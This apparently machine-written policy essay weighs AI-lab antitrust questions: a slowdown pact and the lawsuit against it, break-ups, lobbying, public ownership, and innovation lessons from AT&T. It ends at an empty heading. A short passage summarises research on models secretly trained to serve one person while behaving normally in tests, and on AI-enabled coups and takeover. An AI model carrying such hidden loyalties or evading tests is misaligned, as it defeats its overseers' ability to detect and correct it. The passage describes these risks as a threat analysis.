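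Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, refused to join, which shows the problem with any voluntary pact, since Meta could use the delay to catch up. His refusal also suggests that who runs a company can matter more than how many companies there are. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as other obstacles. Some labs did make sacrifices, however. OpenAI said it would hold off on going public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts.

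On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and that this reduces what subscribers get for their money. They want triple damages, a court order against the alleged conduct and a jury trial, and they hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

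The Sherman Act complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). It presents Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It treats his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. If a court accepts this argument, companies will have a reason not to ask publicly whether their safety plans are legal.

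The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Executives can all support a slowdown without promising one another anything, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough by itself. Lehane's statement is probably the plaintiffs' most useful evidence, because it shows that the companies had been working together privately. But they could have been discussing tests or security without agreeing on a pace of development. The plaintiffs would also have to prove that subscribers received worse models than they otherwise would have, which is difficult when companies keep releasing better ones.

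The complaint doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI safety is too important to leave to private deals between powerful companies. The case was still at the complaint stage on 3 October, with no class certified, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

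Officials were unsympathetic to the labs too. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to limit development together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Trump rejected the calls for regulation and claimed efforts to limit AI were part of a conspiracy. In October the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep rivals out. By then the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The companies were seeking much more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay, so some of the suspicion is understandable.

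### Would guidance be enough?

Antitrust experts mostly oppose an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a panel it had chosen. Most of those who answered thought existing law could separate real safety cooperation from collusion, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another thought technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete. A third preferred regulation set in advance, arguing that the leading developers had shown they lacked the incentives to avoid danger on their own. The Chamber, a business lobby, didn't report how many experts replied, so the survey is only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

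Several experts suggested business review letters. A company describes a planned arrangement to the Department of Justice, which replies with whether it currently intends to sue. These letters could work well for shared safety tests or warnings about new threats. But a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or states, so it wouldn't have prevented the Buist lawsuit. Guidance would help labs with cooperation that is probably legal already, but an agreement on the pace of development would still be risky.

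Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. For example, companies that notify the government of a joint research project can limit any damages to the actual loss, and courts must judge the project under the rule of reason. These protections suit a shared laboratory that studies how models deceive their testers, but they are a poor fit for a promise to hold back a product.

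An American exemption also wouldn't protect the labs abroad. European law has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition, and Constantin notes that the companies have nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver.

### The case for public rules instead of private pacts

Many opponents of monopoly object to letting the largest companies choose the pace of AI development, though they don't necessarily object to a slower pace. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they accept that safety talks need some structure until Washington provides real leadership. They argue more broadly that elected governments should set binding rules for every developer, so that the leading companies would not need a private pact.

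Companies could write a slowdown pact to suit themselves. For example, the four leading labs might agree that nobody should train a model above a certain size without approval from a committee they controlled. The limit might reduce the risk of an accident, but it could also keep a fifth company from overtaking them. Customers could not easily tell which purpose it served. A public agency could overlook the same problems, but it would have to publish its rules, and companies could challenge them in court.

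Two past antitrust cases give this suspicion some support. In 1969 the Department of Justice accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. They settled without admitting guilt and promised not to do so. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. In both cases the companies were accused of slowing technology that protected the public, whereas an AI pact would slow technology that might endanger it. The cases therefore don't show that such a pact would be harmful, only that officials can't assume a shared technical standard serves its stated purpose.

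Private pacts are also weak because Meta can refuse to join and a member can leave when it falls behind. A law would cover Meta and any new developer, and it could impose a penalty large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that competition rules set in advance would probably work better in AI than antitrust cases brought after the harm. They think important parts of the industry are already stable enough to regulate, even though the technology keeps changing. The AI Now Institute also wants clear rules that prevent harm before enforcers have to prove it. Both are mainly concerned with market power, but the same reasoning applies to the pace of development.

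However, the government may not act in time. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months, a badly behaved swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Waiting a year for Congress could use up the time a slowdown was meant to gain. Felstead agrees that a statute would be the cleanest solution but considers it the least likely in the near term. Someone who shares Amodei's timetable could reasonably prefer an imperfect private agreement now, especially one with outside evaluators and an expiry date.

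One possible compromise is for Congress to let labs negotiate limits under an agency's supervision, require them to publish the terms, and give the agency the power to change or end the agreement. The antitrust exemption would cover agreements to limit dangerous capabilities, but not agreements on prices, wages or the division of customers. Opponents could still worry that the agency would defer to the labs, but the labs would find it harder to disguise ordinary collusion as a safety measure.

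### When a government sets the pace

A break-up would interfere much less with a slowdown if the law limited the pace of AI development. Both halves of a divided OpenAI would be subject to the same limit as Google and Anthropic, with a penalty for exceeding it, so they wouldn't need to trust each other or agree on anything. The government would have one more company to inspect, but if the expected penalty exceeded the gain from cheating, the additional company would have no more reason to break the rule than the others.

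A break-up would still make a slowdown harder for labs to finance. Anthropic's minimum spending commitments to Google and Amazon come to roughly $30 billion a year if spread evenly over the contract terms. A lab with such commitments must keep paying while it waits to release a model. A newly divided lab would have less cash to survive the delay and more reason to ask the government to relax the limit. Enforcers could reduce this risk by renegotiating compute contracts as part of the break-up.

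A break-up could also take years, while supporters of pacing want limits within months. The Google search case took five years to reach a decision on a break-up. A government that wanted both policies could limit the pace of development first and consider a break-up later, once it knew whether the limits worked. Without public limits, a horizontal break-up would make a private slowdown somewhat harder to negotiate and expose the new companies to greater legal risk if they tried one.

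## Would a break-up curb the power of AI companies?

The most serious safety argument for a break-up is that governments might lose the ability to make AI companies obey, and with it the ability to limit the pace of AI development. A company that alone controlled the most capable systems could block regulation, dictate terms to governments that relied on it, or help a small group seize power. Safety tests would then matter little, because nobody could force the company to act on the results. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the industry's concentration of power (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

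### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies spend a lot on politics by Washington's standards, but very little compared with what they spend on chips. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta alone spent $5.9 million (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

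Splitting OpenAI would barely affect the industry's lobbying totals. Figures from Issue One, a political reform group, show that six companies spent about $18.7 million on lobbying in the second quarter. Meta spent nearly $6 million, Alphabet $5.3 million, Microsoft about $3 million and Anthropic $1.97 million. OpenAI spent $1.2 million, or 6% of the total, and either half of the company could easily afford that whole budget. Spinning off DeepMind would leave Google with most or all of the 111 lobbyists Alphabet pays.

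A company's size still affects whether it will pay for a campaign by itself. Suppose a safety rule would cost the industry $10 billion, and a $50 million campaign would lower the chance that it passes by one percentage point. The campaign would save the industry $100 million on average. A developer with 60% of the market would save $60 million, so it would pay for the campaign alone. If a court split that developer in half, each successor would save only $30 million, so neither would pay $50 million alone, but both would gain if they shared the cost at $25 million each.

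Companies already have ways to share costs like this. Issue One counted 31 lobbyists from outside firms that represent at least two of the six companies. Wealthy supporters of the industry also pool their money in super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 midterm elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

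The two networks often spent against each other. They put $21.3 million into one New York primary, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most, for a Senate seat in South Carolina. Democrats won control of Congress, helped by anger over data centres, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). In competitive races, most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency groups went to losing candidates (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

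Despite these defeats, the money may still have bought influence. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Money spent on a safe seat can't change who wins, but it can earn the goodwill of someone certain to be in Congress. Politicians may also avoid criticising the industry for fear of becoming its next target, and election results can't show how often that happens.

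Public First's spending contradicts Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, who told POGO that all of the money was on the side of no regulation. The spending suggests that having several companies can limit their political power if they want different laws. But OpenAI and Anthropic disagree because they have different leaders and commercial interests. Two halves of OpenAI would start with much the same interests, so they would probably lobby for the same rules.

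A company can also win over a regulator without spending money on elections. Corrigan (2025) argues in *AI Monopolies Are Coming. Now's the Time to Stop Them* that concentration gives the leading companies more room to shape, block or fight regulation. Vipra and Korinek also worry about regulatory capture, and add that these companies may lobby for rules that keep newcomers out.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, expects capture to begin with the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside each lab. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the lab, while evaluators whom the industry pays well will depend on it. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. A break-up would give evaluators one more possible employer, but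 the whole industry would still pay far more than the government.

### When a government depends on a supplier

A company gains power over a government when officials can't replace what it sells. If one lab's model ran a country's cyber defences and no other model was good enough, the lab could threaten to withdraw it whenever a regulator proposed a fine. The threat is stronger the further the next best model lags behind, and that lag is now usually a matter of months. A horizontal break-up would be most useful if the lag grew much longer, because the government could then buy the best model from either successor.

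The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a case in which a government had other suppliers to turn to. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic later asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

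Courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

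Anthropic had one of the best models in the world and still couldn't impose two conditions on a government customer. That may reassure people who fear that AI companies will dictate to governments, but it is alarming for anyone who fears that a government will misuse AI, because the presence of rivals made it easier to punish a company for refusing. OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance, so the limits did not disappear entirely, but the government chose which company's version to accept.

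More suppliers make a refusal less effective. If each developer has an independent 50% chance of refusing an abusive request, a government has a 50% chance of finding one that will comply when there is one supplier, 94% when there are four, and 97% when there are five. A horizontal break-up now would make little difference because several alternatives already exist. Breaking up a future monopolist would remove what could be the last private veto, though a government might override it anyway. During the dispute, officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production.

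A company's size affects whether it can afford to refuse government demands. Anthropic could lose a $200 million contract and still go public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion a few months later. A smaller lab created by a break-up might give in if it relied on government sales to pay for its next model. A break-up could therefore transfer power from companies to the state, which is an improvement only if courts and elections restrain the state.

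A break-up could also transfer power to the owners of chips. Each half of a divided lab would buy less compute and have less bargaining power with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. None of the four kinds of break-up would divide Nvidia, which has already shown considerable influence. It won the Trump administration's approval to sell AI chips to China, and lawmakers dropped limits on such sales from a defence bill, as Bloomberg Government reported.

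### Control of information

Many people now ask chatbots about the news, laws and candidates, so a developer could influence public opinion by changing its model's answers. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, began mentioning a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed at once because the replies made no sense. A slight bias in answers about one party's tax policy would be much harder to spot, and the easiest way to find it would be to ask several independent models the same questions.

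People can already compare different developers' models, so a sixth developer would add little. It matters more whether the same company owns both a model and the services where people encounter it. Google can put Gemini's answers at the top of its search results, and Grok has the same owner as the social network X. Spinning off DeepMind would separate the model from the search engine, unless Google kept buying answers from the new company. Splitting OpenAI in two would at first leave each new company with half the users, but users could soon move to whichever one had the better product.

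### Seizing power with AI

People who seize power illegally have usually needed a lot of help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research institute Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of those people. They describe three dangers:

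- A head of government or a company could openly build AI systems that obey one leader, then use them in place of soldiers and officials who might refuse.
- Someone could train a model to serve a particular person secretly. The model would behave normally in tests, and it might pass on the same loyalty when it helped to build its successors.
- A few people inside a lab could have sole access to a model far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

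A horizontal break-up helps most with the risk that one group has sole access to the best model. If two companies have that model, neither can use it without facing people with similar tools. The benefit disappears if one company soon pulls ahead or if the two cooperate.

A break-up helps less with secret loyalties. A second company would have experts who could recognise a tampered model, but it would need permission to inspect its rival's systems. A break-up could even spread the problem, because if someone had tampered with the model before the court divided the company, both successors would start with a copy. The order would need to include a search for secret loyalties before the transfer, but nobody yet has a reliable way to find them all.

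A break-up would do least to stop leaders from building AI systems that are openly loyal to them. A president who wanted an AI force that obeyed only them could turn to other suppliers if one refused, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Anthropic. Laws on what military AI may do and who can change its instructions would address this danger more directly.

Having more developers also gives more people access to dangerous capabilities. If 20 people at each lab can use its best model without safeguards, going from five labs to six raises the number of such people from 100 to 120. Any of them could misuse the model or sell a copy. A coup usually requires an advantage over everyone else, but releasing a dangerous virus does not. A horizontal break-up therefore makes a takeover by one lab less likely and catastrophic misuse more likely. Which effect matters more depends partly on whether other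 people's AI systems can defend against an attack once it has begun.

### One Western project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most direct analysis of centralisation, though it concerns a more extreme case than any break-up. It considers merging all Western AGI development into a single project, probably one with close ties to the American government. The table gives its main reasons for and against doing so.

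| Issue | For one project | For several projects |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | The project has no Western rival to beat | Regulation can slow several labs, and they may compete on safety |
| Racing with China | Pooled compute could widen the American lead and leave time to pause | China might centralise too, and bureaucracy could slow the project |
| Theft of models | There are fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them | A bigger prize attracts earlier and more serious attacks |
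| Concentration of power | Designers could build in markets, checks and balances | Rivals can expose wrongdoing and give other people access to advanced AI |

Forethought tentatively concludes that a single AI project would probably be harmful overall because it would concentrate power. A well-designed project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, but its managers could later abandon that policy. A company with rivals can't as easily stop selling its best products, because it would lose customers. Forethought also expects a single project to work more closely with the government than any of several projects would, which would make the project and the government less independent of each other.

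The conclusion depends on several judgements that others could reasonably reject. Forethought thinks governments can regulate a race between Western labs fairly well and can help several labs protect their models. It also puts the risk of catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals below 10%, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. Someone who thought that risk was 50%, or that regulation would fail, might accept more concentrated power in exchange for less racing.

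Forethought reaches a different preference when it changes one assumption. Its *AGI and World Government* takes seriously the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. In that case, the paper favors a temporary project led by a coalition of democracies over a private company. Splitting up developers makes sense as a check on power only if several of them can stay close to the frontier.

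Forethought's analysis is good evidence against merging the leading labs but weaker evidence for dividing one, since adding a fifth lab limits any one lab's power much less than adding a second. Forethought also thinks the quality of regulation matters more than the number of projects. It suggests ways to limit a leading lab without dividing it. For example, a government could require the lab to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one.

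### What each kind of break-up would change

| Break-up | Lobbying | Government dependence | Control of information | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Little change | Helps if one lab is far ahead | Helps only while users stay divided | Ends sole access but adds a lab to guard |
| Lab spin-off | Little change, since the parent keeps its lobbyists | Little change | Separates a model from search and other products | Separates a model from the parent's compute |
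| Vertical separation | May give cloud companies and labs opposing interests | Helps if one company supplies both models and compute | Helps if it covers search and social media | Lets a cloud company refuse to run a dangerous project |
| Unwinding | Almost no change | Almost no change | Almost no change | Almost no change |

Vertical separation seems the most useful of the four for limiting the power of today's largest companies. A lab that wanted to train a model in secret would need another company's data centres, and that company could refuse or tell the government. This check is imperfect because the data centre company may not know what the lab is doing or may not want to lose the sale. Vertical separation also does nothing about a standalone lab with a large lead. Only a horizontal break-up would, and it may come too late. By the time a lab's monopoly was obvious enough for a court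 to divide it, the lab might be able to delay the case or make the government too dependent on it to sue.

### Giving the public a share

Some politicians would rather spread the ownership of AI companies than divide them. In June 2026 Senator Sanders, who had called for breaking up OpenAI the previous autumn, proposed a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others. A public fund would hold the shares and pay Americans. The government would also get voting rights and equal representation on each board so it could block harmful decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders proposes having government take half of Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

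Partial public ownership of AI companies has support well beyond the left. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting*, reported that Altman told Sanders he wanted the public to own a share, though not half. Trump spoke favourably of a partnership with the American public, and his administration had already taken a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. Sanders wants 50% so that the public has power over decisions as well as a share of the money.

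For safety, government directors could be more useful than a break-up. They could delay a dangerous model within weeks, whereas a court case takes years. A government that owned half of every leading lab would also have less reason to care which one came first, so it could press all of them to slow down together.

But a public stake would give the state a reason to protect the companies. Half of Anthropic is worth $750 billion at its listing value. If a safety rule lowered the company's value by 10%, the fund would lose $75 billion, or about $220 for every American. Voters who expected payments from the fund might oppose the rule, and the company could lobby against it in their name. The government already benefits from high profits because it taxes them at 21%. If it also owned half the shares, its claim on each extra dollar of profit would rise to about 60 cents.

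A disaster would also harm the public, so a far-sighted government would still want precautions. Officials who face an election within two years may care more about the next payment. The fund would also gain if the labs charged high prices, and the government might be reluctant to bring an antitrust case against companies it partly owned.

The greater danger is that the plan would give the president, who already commands the armed forces, power over AI companies too. A break-up would keep these powers separate. If the president could choose half the directors of every leading lab, an official who wanted an illegal surveillance system would have allies on the board of any company that objected. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, government directors might have prevented the company from insisting on its conditions. Congress could reduce this danger by giving the fund independent trustees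 with long terms, or by making its shares non-voting. Non-voting shares would spread the profits but leave control with the companies' current leaders, and the government would still lose money whenever it regulated the companies strictly.

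## Would a break-up speed or slow beneficial applications?

People benefit from AI only after someone has invented a useful product, sold it at a price they can afford and got it into use. A break-up can help with one of these steps and harm another. After AT&T was broken up in 1984, for example, American inventors patented more telephone technology, but AT&T's laboratory eventually gave up most of its basic research.

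Suppose a diagnostic tool helps 1 million patients a year, and after two years its developer will replace it with a version that does each patient twice as much good. If we count each patient who uses the better version twice, the benefit over five years is 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 million. A break-up that delayed the new version by a year would reduce this to 7 million if the number of patients stayed the same. If the break-up also lowered the price, the total would be 10.5 million with 50% more patients, but only 7.7 million with 10% more. AI prices have already fallen steeply, so for many uses a further cut might not attract many more customers, and a break-up's effect on invention probably matters more than its effect on price.

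### Profits can encourage or discourage invention

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why a monopolist may have little reason to invent. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from a product and could develop a replacement that would earn $12 billion a year but make the old product worthless. The company would gain only $2 billion a year, while a newcomer with no existing product could gain up to $12 billion. If developing the replacement cost the equivalent of $5 billion a year, only the newcomer would do it.

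AT&T is the standard example of a company holding back a product that threatened its existing business. Its research laboratory, Bell Labs, developed an answering machine in 1934, but managers kept it from the public because they feared it would reduce demand for telephone calls (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023, *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T*). Google may be a more recent example. It invented the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI was first to turn it into a popular chatbot. A chatbot that answers questions directly could reduce Google's search advertising revenue. But Google also had reason to worry that false answers would damage its reputation, so we can't be sure that advertising explains the delay.

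Joseph Schumpeter had taken the opposite view in the 1940s, crediting large companies with much of an economy's progress. Their profits pay for research, and with few rivals to copy them, they keep more of the value of what they invent. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, quotes Arrow's reply that the advantage of having few imitators must be weighed against the profits a monopolist already earns. The survey *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between a company's profit with research and its profit without it. The effect of competition on that difference depends on the market and the type of invention, so theory alone doesn't settle the argument.

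Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994. They treated lower profit margins as a sign of more competition and measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Across 17 industries, innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, in an inverted U. Their preferred estimate implies that innovation peaks when profits, after deducting the cost of capital, are about 5% of sales. If these profits were 10% of sales, patenting would be more than a third lower than at the peak, and if they were zero, it would be about 44% lower.

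Innovation can also change how competitive an industry is, which would distort the result. Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes in competition that came from government policy, such as privatisations under Margaret Thatcher and the European single market, and the curve kept its shape. It had a similar shape when they measured research spending instead of patents, but that result wasn't statistically significant, partly because many British companies didn't have to report research spending before 1990.

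According to one economic theory, companies level with each other innovate to escape competition, because even a small lead would raise their profits. Companies far behind innovate less when competition is strong, because it would take away most of the profit from catching up. The leading AI labs are closely matched, so they already have strong reasons to innovate. A horizontal break-up would add to the pressure to innovate if both successors stayed near the front, but it might discourage them if they fell behind.

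The labs are hard to place on the curve because most of them lose money, partly by choice. Nvidia's margin of about 75% puts it well on the side where more competition should bring more innovation, even allowing for different ways of measuring profit. But none of the four kinds of break-up would divide Nvidia.

### Free patents in 1956

Some of the best evidence comes from two antitrust settlements with AT&T, the parent company of the Bell System. In 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its equipment maker, and to split Western Electric into three competitors. The Defense Department considered Bell vital to national defence and lobbied against the plan. The 1956 settlement left the Bell System whole but required it to license all its existing patents free of charge and keep out of other industries.

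The settlement freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all those in force in the United States. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compared how often other companies' new patents cited these with how often they cited similar patents from outside Bell. In the first five years, citations of Bell's patents rose by 17%, or about 1,000 citations, relative to the comparison group. Citations by start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, and those by large, established companies by only about 6%.

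Innovation did not increase in telephone equipment, the industry the government had wanted to open up. Bell's local telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so rivals could use the patents but had almost nobody to sell to. Innovation increased in other fields, where 58% of the patents had their main use. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore credited the antitrust case with letting the American semiconductor industry get started.

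The extra citations faded by about 1961, roughly when the patents expired, according to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021). But total patenting in the affected fields kept growing faster than in similar fields. In the final version of their study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) describe the increase in innovation as lasting.

So a government can help an invention spread without dividing the company that owns it. An order to license a lab's models might help hospitals and drug companies build on them, though it would do less for a new search engine while Google controlled the places where people search. The comparison with AI is seriously limited, however, because someone who wanted to use a Bell patent still had to design and manufacture a product, while someone who gets a trained model's files can run it almost at once and may be able to remove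 its safeguards.

### More inventors after 1984

The second settlement did break up Bell, separating the local telephone companies from Western Electric, the long-distance service and Bell Labs. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), Watzinger and Schnitzer compared American inventors' patents in 232 groups of technologies where Bell had been active with patents in 6,144 related groups where it had not. The two sets followed nearly the same trend in the 1970s. After AT&T agreed to the split in 1982, patenting in Bell's fields was 19% higher than expected from the comparison groups, or about 1,065 extra patents a year. The uncertainty range is wide, from 7% to 31%.

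After the AT&T break-up, the local telephone companies could choose their suppliers, and Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Companies that already held patents produced 63% of the increase in patents, so the break-up worked partly because capable rivals were ready to enter. Inventors also explored a wider range of technologies. Research spending at other telecommunications companies rose from about 4% of sales to 6%, which suggests that they were inventing more and not just filing more patents.

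Other changes happened at about the same time, including the arrival of software patents and new rules for data services. When Watzinger and Schnitzer left out software and data patents, the increase was still 16%. They also found a 15% rise in oil-related patents after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911.

A weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric served as an estimate of what Bell itself would have done without the split. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this comparison (24% fewer), but about 16 more a year that ranked in the top 10% for later citations.

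These results support vertical separation more than a horizontal break-up. Schnitzer and Watzinger would expect similar benefits today if a company controls something its competitors can't do without and those competitors are ready to enter once they get access. OpenAI doesn't meet the first condition, and cloud providers meet it only partly, because an AI lab can rent from several of them, while a telephone maker in 1980 had to go through Bell.

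There is also some evidence on horizontal break-ups. The economist Felix Poege studied IG Farben, a German chemical company that the Allies broke up after the Second World War, and found that patenting rose strongly in technologies where the break-up reduced concentration. But IG Farben was the product of a 1925 merger, which made it easier to divide than OpenAI would be.

### What became of Bell Labs

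Patent counts leave out much of what Bell Labs was famous for, such as the discovery of radiation left over from the Big Bang. AT&T could afford such research because it was a regulated monopoly with a steady income. In Physics Today's *Bell Labs Reorganizes Research for More Competitive Environment* (1991), John Rowell, a former researcher, described the funding as a tax on telephone bills.

Research at Bell Labs seemed to change little at first. Seven years after AT&T's break-up, the research division still employed about 1,200 scientists and received about 10% of the laboratory's budget, which had grown from $1.6 billion in 1981 to about $2.9 billion, or roughly 20% after inflation. But in July 1990 the head of research, Arno Penzias, told his staff that the era of university-style research was over. He reorganised the division to serve AT&T's businesses more directly.

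The larger decline came later. In the late 1970s, 300 to 400 people did basic research in the physical sciences at Bell Labs. By 2001 there were about 60, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (2001). Many former researchers said in Feder's *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* (2008) that basic physics there was dead. The laboratory's head of research disagreed, saying that about 20% of its 850 staff still did undirected research.

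The 1984 break-up probably contributed to Bell Labs' decline by ending its steady income, but it can't explain all of it. AT&T chose to put Bell Labs into a new company, Lucent, in 1996, and Lucent's business collapsed after 2000. IBM, Xerox and General Electric also cut back their laboratories, though no one had ordered them to split up. Watzinger and Schnitzer's patent data end in 1990, so they include the new competitors' inventions but miss most of the laboratory's decline. If an independent DeepMind followed the same course, its researchers might carry on much as before for several years, and the loss of long-term projects would become clear only after people had judged the break-up a success.

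### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Most companies that make AI applications pay for access to someone else's model. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) reports that nine in ten start-ups in the summer 2025 class of Y Combinator, a start-up programme, built their businesses around AI. Nearly all of these depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which also sell their own applications.

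In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a start-up that makes a coding tool, from its Claude models after reports that OpenAI might buy the start-up. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic was also promoting its own coding tool, Claude Code, to the same programmers as Windsurf. OpenAI never completed the purchase.

The developers' contracts allow more such decisions. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing products with its models unless it approves. Google and OpenAI have narrower bans on developing competing models. Anthropic also cut off OpenAI in August 2025 and xAI in January 2026, but both were using Claude to help test or develop rival models. Cutting them off is easier to defend than cutting off a company that only makes applications.

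A cut-off does less harm if the customer can switch to another model. Suppose a start-up would have to spend $20 million to build a medical application that would bring in $30 million, and it sees a 40% chance that its supplier will cut it off. If it has no alternative, it expects to receive only $18 million and won't build the application. If it could switch after a cut-off and still receive $15 million, it expects $24 million and will go ahead. Brookings thinks most application makers can switch now, because the leading models are about equally good at coding and Chinese open-weight models are a cheap alternative.

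A horizontal break-up would give application makers one more supplier, which would matter mainly if one developer pulled far ahead. Both successors would probably sell applications too, so they would still have a conflict of interest when supplying rival application makers. Separating cloud computing from models wouldn't remove that conflict either, because Anthropic, for example, could still sell both Claude and Claude Code. Only banning model companies from selling applications would remove it.

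Brookings opposes banning model developers from building applications because they bring useful skills to products such as coding tools. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and a year later it had about the same market share as its two main rivals, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. A ban would have kept it off the market. Ramzanali and Wheeler would also let model companies build applications, but with a rule against unfair discrimination.

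Partnerships between labs and larger companies can help applications too. Barnett sees them as an efficient division of labour, and points out that Microsoft put OpenAI's models into its office software while OpenAI stayed free to sell elsewhere. OpenAI reportedly offered businesses its most advanced models for much less than Microsoft charged for competing products. If Microsoft's money let OpenAI enter the market earlier, customers got a new product and a lower price.

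Barnett also reports that large technology companies invested in 648 AI companies between mid-2019 and the end of 2025, mostly makers of applications and tools. The real number is smaller because he added up each investor's total, which counts some companies more than once. The model developer AI21, for example, appears under five investors. Young companies could struggle to replace this money, so a ban on new investments would probably slow applications more than forcing Microsoft to sell its shares in OpenAI would, since OpenAI has already spent Microsoft's money.

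### An example from biology

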